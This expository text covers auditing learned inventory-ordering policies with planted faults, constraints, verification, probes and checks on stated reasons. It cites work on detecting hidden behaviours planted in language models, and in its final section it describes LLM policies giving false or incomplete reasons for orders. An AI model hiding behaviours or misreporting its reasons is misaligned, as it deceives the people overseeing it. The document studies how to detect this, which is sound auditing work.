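The pass rates apply only to the kinds of fault the buyer planted, and they can also depend on how she planted them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and had an automated investigator look for them. With its best tool, the investigator succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned it from example conversations. The buyer could therefore plant a promotion fault in several ways, such as by shuffling the promotion plan, delaying it by a month or leaving promotions out of the training data.

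Faults that nobody has thought of are harder to plan for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations often reveal a misleading cue when people already suspect it, but are less effective at revealing cues they don't suspect. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo found that people shown such explanations failed to identify defective models and relied mostly on the models' predictions. Thomas and colleagues based their planted faults on real mistakes collected from 2,787 posts by developers. A chain can base its planted faults on its own records of bad orders, and add a new one whenever a policy fails in a way that no check caught.

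## Building the expected structure in, or proving it

Tests only sample a policy's responses, so they can miss faults in situations that nobody tried. A retailer can rule out some faults more firmly by restricting what the network can compute, or by proving how it behaves across a whole range of inputs. Penalties during training and policies that people can read also help, though they guarantee less than they seem to.

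### A target that the network can undo

Alibaba's network doesn't output an order directly. It outputs a target for total stock, and a fixed formula turns the target into an order:

order = max(target(I, x) − total stock, 0)

Here I is the stock on hand and on order, and x is everything else the network receives, such as the season and upcoming promotions. The formula looks like the base-stock rule, but its target also depends on I, so each extra pack in stock may not reduce the order by one. If the target rises with stock, the order may fall more slowly, stay the same or rise.

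The table shows three possible targets for the supermarket coffee. All three give the usual order of 140 packs when the chain has 242 packs on hand or on order.

| Packs on hand and on order | Order if the target is always 382 | Order if the target is stock + 140 | Order if the target is 1.5 × stock + 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 242 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 300 | 82 | 140 | 169 |
| 350 | 32 | 140 | 194 |

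The formula can produce any ordering policy, because the network can output any order plus total stock, and subtracting the stock then leaves that order. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the network "can in principle learn to undo these mappings". They present the formula as a way to steer training towards sensible orders.

They combine it with a second formula that sets the target to a weighted sum of five numbers: short-term and long-term past demand, short-term and long-term forecast demand, and a constant. The network sets the weights for each situation. The researchers write that this ensures larger orders when demand is higher, but the published formula doesn't rule out negative weights.

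The formulas improved results in an offline test on 5,000 products, in which Alibaba compared versions of the network trained by the method it later deployed. Removing both formulas raised the share of days out of stock by 10.1 percentage points and lengthened turnover time by 6.1 days. With another training method, the formulas made much less difference. Each version had only ten rounds of tuning, at about a day per round, so part of the benefit may be that the formulas make a good network easier to find.

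For promotions, the second formula matters because Alibaba retrains on the most recent 90 days of data. A network trained from scratch in late October would have no Double 11 in its training data. If its weights on forecast demand are positive and steady, a forecast that includes the festival will still raise the target. The formula doesn't guarantee such weights, so the buyer has to test for them.

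### Restrictions that hold everywhere

A chain can guarantee how orders respond to stock by leaving the stock level out of the inputs to the network that sets the target. The order then falls by exactly one pack for each extra pack in stock until it reaches zero, even in situations absent from the training data. Maggiar and colleagues report that this change improves the learned policy in the simplest inventory problem, where goods arrive at once and such a rule is optimal. They also call it fragile, because a small change in how the business works can make the rule wrong. For example, when customers don't wait for out-of-stock goods and deliveries take time, the best order often falls by less than one pack for each extra pack in stock, so the guarantee would prevent the network from learning the best policy.

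For promotions, a different restriction ensures that a larger planned lift can't lower the order, whatever the other inputs are. This holds if every weight between the planned lift and the order is zero or positive, and the output of every nonlinear step in between never falls as its input rises. Networks built this way are called monotonic. Maggiar and colleagues decided against them because they can't express limits such as "by at most one unit", and because the constraints make a network either less flexible or harder to train.

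Restricting the policy can also support a guarantee about cost. Xie, Ma and Xin (*VC Theory for Inventory Policies*, 2026) study policies made up only of order-up-to levels, such as 52 weekly levels for a year. They compare a policy's average cost on N past demand sequences with its expected cost on new sequences of the same kind. If the lead time is fixed and customers wait for out-of-stock items, they prove that the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and doesn't grow with the number of periods. Surprisingly, the gap can grow slightly with the number of periods for a policy with only two numbers, a stock level that triggers an order and a level to order up to.

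Halving the gap takes four times as many sequences, and the sequences must be independent. If each one is a year of demand for the chocolates, four years of data give N = 4. Other products from the same years add less information than the same number of independent sequences would. The best policy of this restricted form may be worse than the best policy overall, but the paper's simulations suggest that the restriction can still be worthwhile when data are scarce.

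### Penalising violations during training

Maggiar and colleagues' structural penalty, which they also used in the Favorita experiment, leaves the network's form free. It targets the properties that theory predicts for lost sales with a lead time: an extra unit lowers the order by between zero and one unit, and units due later lower it most. Each property can take the form g ≤ 0:

- ∂q/∂y_k ≤ 0
- −1 − ∂q/∂y_k ≤ 0
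- ∂q/∂y_i − ∂q/∂y_j ≤ 0 when i is later than j

where q is the order and y_k the stock due in k periods. (The paper prints the first two with their signs reversed. This is presumably a misprint, because its penalised policies moved in the direction the theory predicts.) Training then maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [Rₜ − λ Σ max(0, g)²]

where Rₜ is the reward in period t, γ gives later periods less weight, and λ sets the severity of the penalty. The inner sum runs over all the inequalities. If one more unit in stock raises the order by 0.3 units, the first inequality adds a penalty of 0.09λ. If it lowers the order by half a unit, neither of the first two adds anything. The training software can already calculate these slopes, so the extra computation is small.

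The penalty had little effect on reward, changing it by between −0.26% and +0.07% across six lead times and five values of λ. The largest loss came with the longest lead time and the most severe penalty. Maggiar and colleagues attribute some of the losses to slower learning, since they stopped every training run after the same number of rounds. In the examples they plotted, orders from policies trained with the penalty followed the theory more closely.

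The penalty does not guarantee the expected structure, because it applies only to states that occur during training. Maggiar and colleagues can only hope that the better behaviour carries over to other states. It sometimes does, since the penalty helped to prevent runaway orders after the earthquake in the Favorita data. Squaring the violations also makes the penalty for small ones tiny, so an order that rises by 0.01 units for each extra unit in stock adds only 0.0001λ.

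Maggiar and colleagues mention a variant by Liu and colleagues (2020), which applies the penalty at points drawn evenly from the whole range of inputs. This covers rare states better, though any finite sample leaves gaps. When a network has 190 inputs, as in one of Alibaba's tests, most such points would be combinations that never occur in a real business.

A retailer could penalise faulty promotion responses in the same way. The training program could run the network with and without the promotion and add a penalty whenever the promotion raises the order by less than 0.75u or more than 1.25u, where u is the planned lift in packs. It would have to skip states with so much stock that the correct order is zero. It should also include invented promotions in June, because a penalty applied only to November sales would leave the autumn policy unchanged.

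*A Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Two-Echelon Inventory Control* (Modi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) also used a monotonicity penalty. Its two networks planned production and ordered raw material for a simulated factory with five products. Total cost was 2.2% lower than under a base-stock policy. But the paper's formula for base-stock levels multiplies the usual safety stock by average daily demand, which was five units per product. If their program used that formula, the base-stock policy held five times the normal safety stock and was easy to beat. Average demand in the main simulation was also the same every day, so the comparison didn't test how the networks handle seasons or promotions.

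### One curve for each input

A policy that people can read allows a buyer to check the rule herself. Siems, Schambach and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management*, trained policies of the form

order = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where β is a constant and each f is a small neural network that receives only one input. The buyer can plot each f as a curve. Unlike most explanations of a network, the curves are exact, because the policy does nothing except add them up.

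This form would expose two of the three coffee policies described at the start:

- The calendar policy has a curve for the date that jumps by 200 packs in late October, and a flat curve for the planned lift. The buyer would see at once that it ignores the promotion plan.
- The autumn policy can't exist in this form. It responds to a sale in November but not in June, and an additive policy's response to a sale is the same in every month.
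- The intended policy has a curve for the planned lift that rises by one pack for each pack of lift.

(A final step that replaces negative orders with zero doesn't affect these conclusions, as long as the chain isn't overstocked.)

If every past sale fell on 11 November with a lift of 200, training could still split the effect arbitrarily between the date and the plan, such as 100 packs for each. The data also don't determine the curve at a lift of 400. But the buyer can see both faults in the curves before the chain runs an unusual promotion. Her reading is less reliable when inputs overlap. If the policy receives both a promotion marker and a forecast that includes the promotion, she has to add the two responses together.

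The drawback of an additive policy is that its inputs can't interact. If a promotion doubles sales, the right addition is 20 packs a day for the coffee and two for a product that sells two a day, but an additive policy with a promotion marker would have to add the same number for both. Expressing orders in inventory days removes this problem, but the policy still can't represent other interactions, such as a promotion that works better in hot weather.

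Siems and colleagues tested their policies on a simulated supply chain with three stages. The policies took 33 inputs: the stock at each stage and the last ten orders from each. Over 60 periods, the additive policies earned an average of 793 in the middle half of runs, compared with 730 for standard networks. In longer runs of up to 420 periods, the additive policies stopped being profitable, while the standard networks remained profitable. The researchers suspect that the missing interactions caused this but haven't confirmed it.

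A buyer could have read every curve of these policies without noticing that problem. The curves show exactly how one order depends on the inputs, but the losses built up over many orders, each of which changed the stock for the next. She would still need to simulate the policy over the full period she plans to use it.

Another approach is to keep the original policy and fit a simpler copy to its decisions. Siems and colleagues describe work by Bravo and Shaposhnik (2020), who calculated optimal inventory policies, then fitted one model to the decision whether to order and another to the quantity. A retailer could do the same with a trained network, using a decision tree short enough to read. But what the retailer learns from the tree is certain to be true only of the tree. With weekly orders and one promotion a year, a tree could match the network's orders in 51 weeks out of 52 and still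 be wrong about the promotion. The retailer should therefore either use the tree to place orders or compare the tree with the network specifically on promotions.

### Ordering rules written as code

*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write ordering rules as short programs. The model receives 100 days of demand data and a description of the product, which may include promotions and written notes about unusual events. It writes a rule, a simulator calculates what the rule would have cost over those 100 days, and the model uses the result to write a better one. Anyone who can read code can inspect the final rule.

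Before using a new rule, the system compares it with a reference rule on m replayed demand histories. The new rule passes only if

average saving − B√(2 ln(2N/δ)/m) ≥ ξ

where B is the most that the two rules' costs can differ on one history, N is the maximum number of comparisons the system makes, and δ is the accepted probability of error. The allowance ξ covers differences between past and future demand. If no rule passes, the chain uses the reference rule.

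Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ in each period, the chosen rule's expected cost is no higher than the reference rule's. The proof assumes that ξ is large enough and that the statistical margin is valid. To guarantee an improvement, they must also assume that the language model has some chance of writing a better rule.

Making the margin small enough to be useful requires a lot of data. With five classical rules, last period's rule and 60 new candidates, N is 125. If δ is 5% and the chain has 12 histories, the margin is 1.19B, which is more than the largest possible saving, so no new rule could pass. Reducing the margin to a tenth of B takes about 1,700 histories. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues adjusted the margin for short records.

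The final rule beat the best of the five classical rules in 25 of 30 simulated test cases (83%), compared with 13 for the same language model before its special training. Costs fell by an average of 15.9% in the successful cases. The 83% came from the best stage of training, and the success rate on the same cases fell to 67% after further training. If the researchers also used these cases to choose the stage, 83% is probably too optimistic. On real retail data, the success rate was 67%.

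The guarantee covers cost and doesn't show that the rule is the intended one. If the coffee's sale fell on 11 November in every replayed history, the calendar policy written as a program could easily pass the cost comparison. A buyer who read the program would notice that it never uses the promotion plan. If the chain later cancelled the sale, the future would differ from the past by more than ξ allows, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

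### How a solver proves a property

Formal verification can check every input in a chosen region without requiring a readable policy. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) define a property by a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The policy violates the property if any input in the region produces a forbidden output. In one of their examples, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead must never choose to move forward, even if its sensor readings are slightly wrong.

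The buyer might want to prove that, for every state in a region, planning a promotion never lowers the order. This property involves two orders, so she joins two copies of the network and gives both the same state, except that only one has the promotion planned. The joined network outputs the order with the promotion minus the order without it, and she must prove that this difference is never negative.

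One kind of solver searches for an input that produces a forbidden output. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Once the solver assumes which units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, and the solver checks whether they allow a negative difference anywhere in the region. If no combination of zero and nonzero units allows one, the solver has proved the property. Otherwise it returns a state that violates the property, called a counterexample.

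Another kind calculates limits on the output for the whole region at once. If the lower limit on the difference is zero or more, the property holds. But the limits may include negative numbers that the policy never produces. When they do, the solver splits the region and calculates limits for each part, a method called branch and bound.

With s packs on hand and on order, the intended coffee policy orders max(582 − s, 0) packs with the sale and max(382 − s, 0) without it. The solver first calculates lower and upper limits for each order separately, then subtracts the highest order without the sale from the lowest order with it.

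| Packs on hand and on order | Order with the sale | Order without the sale | Lowest possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 600 | 0 to 582 | 0 to 382 | −382 |
| 0 to 200 | 382 to 582 | 182 to 382 | 0 |
| 200 to 400 | 182 to 382 | 0 to 182 | 0 |
| 400 to 600 | 0 to 182 | 0 | 0 |

The first row doesn't prove the property, because it combines the order with the sale at 600 packs of stock and the order without the sale at zero packs. After the split, the lowest possible difference is zero in every part, which proves the property for all stock levels from 0 to 600.

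Suppose a faulty network reacts too strongly to stock when a sale is planned, and orders max(582 − 1.6s, 0). At 242 packs, the level in the log, the sale still raises the order, from 140 to 195, so a test on logged situations would miss the fault. A solver would find that the sale lowers the order at some higher stock levels, and might return 350 packs as an example, where the chain orders 22 with the sale and 32 without it.

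### What limits the proof

The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network. If 100 units can each be active or inactive, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers can dismiss most of them without checking each one, but Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard and the worst-case time grows exponentially. JD.com's network has about 930,000 parameters, and Alibaba describes using networks with up to billions, so a buyer can't assume that a solver will finish.

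She can make the task easier by fixing most inputs at their logged values and letting only stock and the planned lift vary. Each proof would then cover one product on one day, and she could repeat it for several hundred products. This would cover much more than testing a few stock levels for each product, but much less than a proof for all products and dates. Some methods instead estimate the probability of a violation. They can handle larger networks but don't rule out every violation.

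As in the one-step tests, the promotion marker and the sales forecast have to change together. Otherwise the solver may return counterexamples from states that never occur. The buyer can exclude these states by adding an equation that links the forecast to the planned lift. She then assumes that the forecasting program follows this equation, which the proof doesn't check.

Like a one-step test, a proof about single orders can miss problems that build up over time. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that follow a policy over many steps. These methods need a model of the policy's environment, which for a retailer includes customers and suppliers, and their bounds become looser with each step. Proving that stock never exceeds the warehouse's capacity during a season would therefore be much harder than proving that a promotion never lowers a single order. Each retrained network also needs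 a new proof.

### Proving more of the rule

The property "planning a promotion never lowers the order" is as weak in a proof as in a metamorphic test, because a solver could prove it for the calendar policy or for a policy that orders 140 packs every week.

The buyer might also require a stronger property: for any planned lift u between 50 and 400 packs, in any month, and with no more than 380 packs on hand and on order, the promotion raises the order by 0.75u to 1.25u. The constant and calendar policies fail because their orders don't change with the promotion, and the autumn policy fails in June. Proving this property would establish the dependence claim for the whole region and a good part of the rule claim. It wouldn't show that the planned lift is accurate, or that the order is right when there is no promotion.

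She could keep adding properties, such as that each extra pack in stock lowers the order by exactly one, or that the date makes no difference once the forecast and the plan are fixed. With exact properties like these for every input, and one correct order to start from, she would have determined the order in every state. She would then have written the ordering policy herself, and the chain could run it without a network. Retailers train networks because nobody can write down the right order for a million combinations of products and warehouses. Proofs can therefore cover the parts of the rule that people know how to state, such as the response to a planned lift. For the rest, such as how much safety stock an unusual product needs, the chain still depends on tests and results.

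## Looking inside the network and reading its stated reasons

The tests and proofs so far deal with a network's inputs and orders. A buyer can also examine the calculation in between to check whether the network represents the coming promotion and whether the order depends on that representation. If the same internal quantity raises the order before promotions in both June and November, she has some reason to expect it to do so before one in March.

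### Reading the promotion, then changing it

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. Suppose a tiny network for the supermarket coffee has only two. The first, p, is the lift of the sale in the promotion plan. The second, d, is 1 in the last week of October and 0 otherwise. With 242 packs on hand and on order, two versions of the network might calculate:

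- Calendar version: order = 140 + 0 × p + 200 × d
- Intended version: order = 140 + 1 × p + 0 × d

Before the November sale, p is 200 and d is 1, so both versions order 340 packs.

The buyer starts with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations:

reading = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + c

The h's are the activations. She chooses the weights w and the constant c so that the reading matches the planned lift on some days, then tests the probe on other days. Here p alone gives a perfect reading in both versions. The probe shows that the information is present in both, even though the calendar version multiplies it by zero.

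She tests whether the network uses the information by changing the activations and letting the network finish its calculation. Setting p to 0 lowers the intended version's order to 140 but leaves the calendar version's order at 340.

In a larger network, information about the promotion may be spread over many activations. She can then move them all along the probe's weights, replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength of the change. To remove the representation, she subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

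h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)]w

Any large enough disturbance can change an order, so she should repeat the test with random directions of the same length.

Another method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies it to a network that counts objects in images. One image contained a single object, and another contained the same object plus a second. Copying the shared object's middle-layer activations from the one-object run into the two-object run changed the count from 2 to 1. The activations for one object evidently carried information about the total. Information about a promotion could likewise appear in a part of the network where the buyer wouldn't expect it.

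She should also fit and test the probe on edited days, including some late-October days without a sale and some June days with one. The coffee's sale always falls on 11 November, so a probe fitted to the log could use d and appear to find the promotion in a network that never received the plan.

### What the probe has to beat

A probe may score well only because the answer was easy to read from the inputs. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, checked for this in Toto, a network that forecasts computer-system measurements such as disk usage. They probed its activations for four properties of each time series. For comparison, they trained other models on the raw data, probed a copy of Toto with random parameters, and fitted probes to shuffled labels.

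The scores below are averages over five ways of splitting the data. They weight rare and common answers equally, and a perfect score is 1.

| Property of the series | Toto's activations | Best model on raw data | Toto with random parameters | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between measurements | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.486 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.321 |
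| Kind of system | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.317 |
| Number of variables | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.217 |

The first two properties are easier to read from Toto's activations than from the raw data, at least for the models the researchers tried. The kind of system is about equally easy to read from either. The number of variables is obvious from the raw data, so finding it in the activations shows little about what Toto learned.

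If a policy's inputs include a promotion marker, a probe on the raw inputs would read it perfectly, as it would the number of variables. The buyer learns more by probing for something the network has to compute, such as how many extra packs today's order must cover. For the coffee order of 28 October, that number is 200 if the sale is on 11 November and zero if it is on 16 November, because the next order arrives on the 14th. The number would be hard to calculate with a linear probe on the raw inputs, since it depends on the sale's date, its lift and the delivery schedule together.

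### Plans inside a puzzle-playing agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete demonstration of these steps. It studies an agent trained by reward, without an explicit model of the game, to play the computer game Sokoban. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the agent benefits from looking ahead.

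For each square, they probed for whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and for the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. They took the correct answers from what the agent later did. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the board, so the activations held information about future moves that simple probes could not get from the board.

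The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the relevant direction to those of a square at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of 200 levels, the agent itself had to take the long route, and in another set of 200, it had to push a box along it.

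| Layer changed | Agent's detour, probe weights | Agent's detour, random weights | Box's detour, probe weights | Box's detour, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The representations clearly affect what the agent does. Without the random weights as a control, the 56.2% in the first row would look like a larger effect than it is. These weights varied widely in how well they worked, so a buyer should try many random directions instead of one.

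An ordering network would be harder to study. The Sokoban agent's activations have the same layout as the board, which gave the researchers a good idea of where to look. An ordering network's activations may have no layout that matches its future deliveries.

Delivery routing is closer to a retailer's work. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) studied networks that build a round trip one stop at a time. In one of these, LEHD, they strengthened the representations of stops two to five moves ahead on an alternative route, without directly changing those of the two competing next stops. They measured whether this shifted the network's preference towards the alternative, using random directions and random future stops as controls. They report that the representations of future stops causally affect LEHD's choices.

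Another of the networks, POMO, had a simpler habit of working clockwise around its starting point. Askari and colleagues attribute this habit to training on evenly scattered stops. The habit led to poor routes when the stops were in clusters. After they retrained POMO on clustered maps, its pattern changed and its routes improved. Finding the habit required only an analysis of the order in which POMO visited the stops, not a probe.

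### Seasons inside forecasting networks

Many ordering systems, including JD.com's, use a separate sales forecast, so the representation of a season may be in the forecasting network. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of trends and cycles in large networks trained on many kinds of time series. Using generated straight lines and sine waves, they found that linear probes could tell some of these patterns apart at particular layers.

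They then calculated the difference between the median activations for sine waves and for straight lines. When they added it to the activations while the network processed a flat series, the output became a wave. Adding the difference for an upward trend produced a rising line, and a mixture of the two produced a rising wave. The changes had to cover the whole input series to work as intended. The published plots show the effect clearly but don't measure its size.

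This shows that the added activations can produce a season in the output, but not that the network relies on them when it forecasts a real season. Testing that would require removing them while the network forecasts a seasonal series and seeing whether the forecast goes flat.

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) removed parts of a forecasting network's activations. These parts were features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Mishra labelled the features by comparing when they were active with known patterns in artificial data. The last layer of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the past values, had 1,439 seasonality features, while a middle layer had 45.

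Removing 64 features from the middle layer raised the forecast error from 2.61 to 25.32, while removing 64 from the last layer lowered it from 3.62 to 2.73. The middle layer, where removals increased the error most, was not the layer with the most recognisable seasonal features. But Mishra chose the features by the size of their contribution rather than by their labels, so this wasn't a direct test of seasonality.

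Mishra also removed features one at a time. The error rose in all 392 trials, which Mishra takes as evidence that the network uses every feature tested. A run of 200 features from the last encoder layer casts doubt on this. Single removals raised the error by an average of 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, yet removing the features cumulatively, up to all 200, left the error almost unchanged, at 3.58 instead of 3.59. Perhaps most of the 2.37 came from replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's approximation, regardless of which feature was removed. Running the approximation with no features removed would show whether this is so.

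Changing a representation can also affect the output less than the probe's reading suggests. For series that were about to be calm, Mavani and colleagues replaced some or all of Toto's activations with those from a series about to have a large spike. The probe's reading for future spikes rose as intended. But at every strength they tried, the forecasts were spikier than those made with a randomly chosen donor series in fewer than half of the cases on average. The comparison isn't perfect, because the random donors may have differed in other ways too. Still, a buyer who checked only the probe's reading would have thought her intervention had worked, so she also has to measure its effect on the order.

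A very active feature is also not necessarily an important one. Yıldırım (2026) multiplied the ten most active features in a small forecasting network by five in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*. This changed the forecasts by an average of about 0.03, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

A failed probe is also weak evidence, because a network might represent a yearly cycle in a form that a linear probe can't recover. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that frequency-related properties were among the hardest to read with linear probes.

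### How close this has come to a working ordering policy

No published study appears to have combined a probe with an intervention on an ordering, pricing or promotion policy that a company runs. The plan read-back check in Iyer's retail audit was a probe, but of forecasting models and without an intervention.

The closest work on inventory is a simulation. Haines and Baisa (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand*, trained ordering networks for a product whose average demand switched at random between 5 and 25 units a day. One network had a memory that carried over from day to day, and the other received only the current state and the last five days' demand. With instant delivery, their average rewards were almost the same, 1,737.9 with memory and 1,723.5 without. With a ten-day lead time, the average reward was 328.9 with memory and 151.4 without.

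The researchers compressed the 128 numbers in the network's memory into two and plotted them. With instant delivery, days of high and low demand formed overlapping but distinguishable clusters. With a ten-day lead time, the two kinds of day were mixed together, and the plot mainly reflected stock and deliveries. Haines and Baisa call these results direct evidence that the network infers the state of demand.

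The plots are weaker evidence than that, because the clusters could reflect the latest demand figure, which the network received directly. Demand followed a Poisson distribution in each state, so guessing "high" whenever a single day's demand reaches 13 units would be right about 99.7% of the time. The mixing at ten days doesn't show that the information was gone either, because the plot left out dimensions that could hold it. Comparing a probe on all 128 numbers with one on the raw inputs would be more informative. Changing the represented demand state and measuring the next order would then test whether the network uses it.

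### From a mechanism to the intended rule

Suppose a retailer did all this and found that one internal quantity tracks the extra packs an order must cover, and that removing it lowers the order by the right amount in both June and November. This would support the rule claim better than the order figures alone, because it suggests that one calculation handles both sales, but it would still cover only part of the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of such research, describes current work as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks. The part a buyer has examined may not be the part that determines orders for imported goods or unusually deep discounts.

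A network can also have backup pathways, so removing one representation changes nothing. If the plan and the sales forecast can each raise the order alone, the buyer has to remove both representations together, as she did with the date and the countdown.

Forecasting networks contain a good deal of repetition. Wiliński and colleagues found long runs of layers with similar activations. When they skipped the layers inside these runs in one network and then fine-tuned it, its error on one standard data set rose only from 0.385 to 0.388. The fine-tuning may have repaired some damage, so this doesn't prove that other layers in the original network could already replace the skipped ones. Still, the result makes a small effect from removing one layer's representation hard to interpret.

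Naming a mechanism takes judgement, even when it has been well tested. The quantity that the buyer calls "planned promotion" might respond to any expected rise in demand, such as one caused by a heatwave, and that could be acceptable for ordering stock. If the network adds the full lift for discounts up to 30% but only half of it for deeper ones, it could be described as following the intended rule with errors or as following a different rule. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that there is "no precise notion of a valid interpretation". The buyer can make the decision less arbitrary by writing down beforehand how far the mechanism may depart from the rule, as she did for the orders.

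For a simple input such as a promotion marker, changing the input takes less work than looking inside the network and tests the order more directly. Looking inside is more useful when an input test fails and the team needs to know why, or when the relevant information is spread over inputs that are hard to edit separately.

### When the policy writes down a reason

A policy built on a language model can write "stocking up for Double 11" next to its order. This explanation is much easier to read than activations, but it is also an output of the model and can be false, just as a manager's explanation of a chart can be. For example, the calendar policy could print the same words every October.

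*ReasonCast* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Alibaba, tests whether written information about events affects a forecast. It combines a numerical forecasting network with a language model that receives information about promotions, holidays and prices. An agent chooses whether to leave the numerical forecast alone, adjust it using the available information, or first look for more evidence. For holidays and very large sales, a fixed rule prevents the agent from leaving the forecast alone, so the system always considers the event.

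When the language model does consider an event, it fills in a form with the event's relevance and type, whether demand will rise or fall, and the shape, overall size and peak of the change. It also writes a short description of the expected trend. Another part of the system turns these answers into numbers that adjust the forecast.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 15,696 product categories over 15 separate weeks between November 2025 and May 2026. They measured total forecast error as a percentage of total sales. The error was 39.10% in the categories most sensitive to holidays, compared with 42.39% for the best alternative, and 20.89% in those most sensitive to very large sales, compared with 22.14%. In quiet weeks, forcing the system to use event information raised the error from 7.91% to 9.59%, and the agent avoided this by leaving the forecast unchanged. The study didn't measure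 orders or stock, so it doesn't show whether the better forecasts led to better purchasing.

The researchers also reversed every answer on the form, along with the written description, and left the sales history unchanged. The error rose in 13 of the 15 weeks, by an average of 2.67 percentage points over all 15. In the worst week it rose by 25.33 points. The content of the text therefore affects the forecast, which a readable explanation alone could not establish. But because everything changed at once, the test doesn't show which part mattered. The effect might come entirely from the stated size of the event and not from the description. The test also doesn't show why the language model gave those answers.

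A well-formed explanation did not always improve the forecast. After the first stage of training, the language model filled in the form correctly every time, but using its answers made the forecast worse in 16.20% of cases. Further training against actual forecast errors reduced that share to 15.08%.

A buyer can test a stated reason for an order with the same edits she used before. Suppose a policy orders 340 packs of coffee in late October and outputs the reason "stocking up for Double 11". She removes the Double 11 sale from the plan, keeps the date the same and runs the policy again.

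| New order | New written reason | What this suggests about the original reason |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | No longer mentions the sale | The sale did affect the order |
| 340 | No longer mentions the sale | The text followed the plan, but the order didn't |
| 340 | Still mentions the sale | Neither the text nor the order depended on the plan |
| 140 | Still mentions the sale | The order followed the plan, but the text didn't |

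Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a reviewer should run each version of the input many times. If the policy writes its reason before choosing the order quantity, the reviewer can also edit the reason, for example to "ordinary week", and let the policy continue. If the order stays the same, the stated reason probably didn't affect it. If the policy writes its reason after choosing the quantity, editing the reason can't change the order, so the reviewer has to change the inputs instead.

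A true reason can still be incomplete. She could check for this by adding a note to the policy's inputs saying that the supplier would like an order for 500 packs. If the order rises to 500 and the policy still writes only "stocking up for Double 11", the explanation has left out what raised the order. Repeating this for a few hundred products, with different kinds of note, would let her estimate how often the written reasons omit something that changed the decision.
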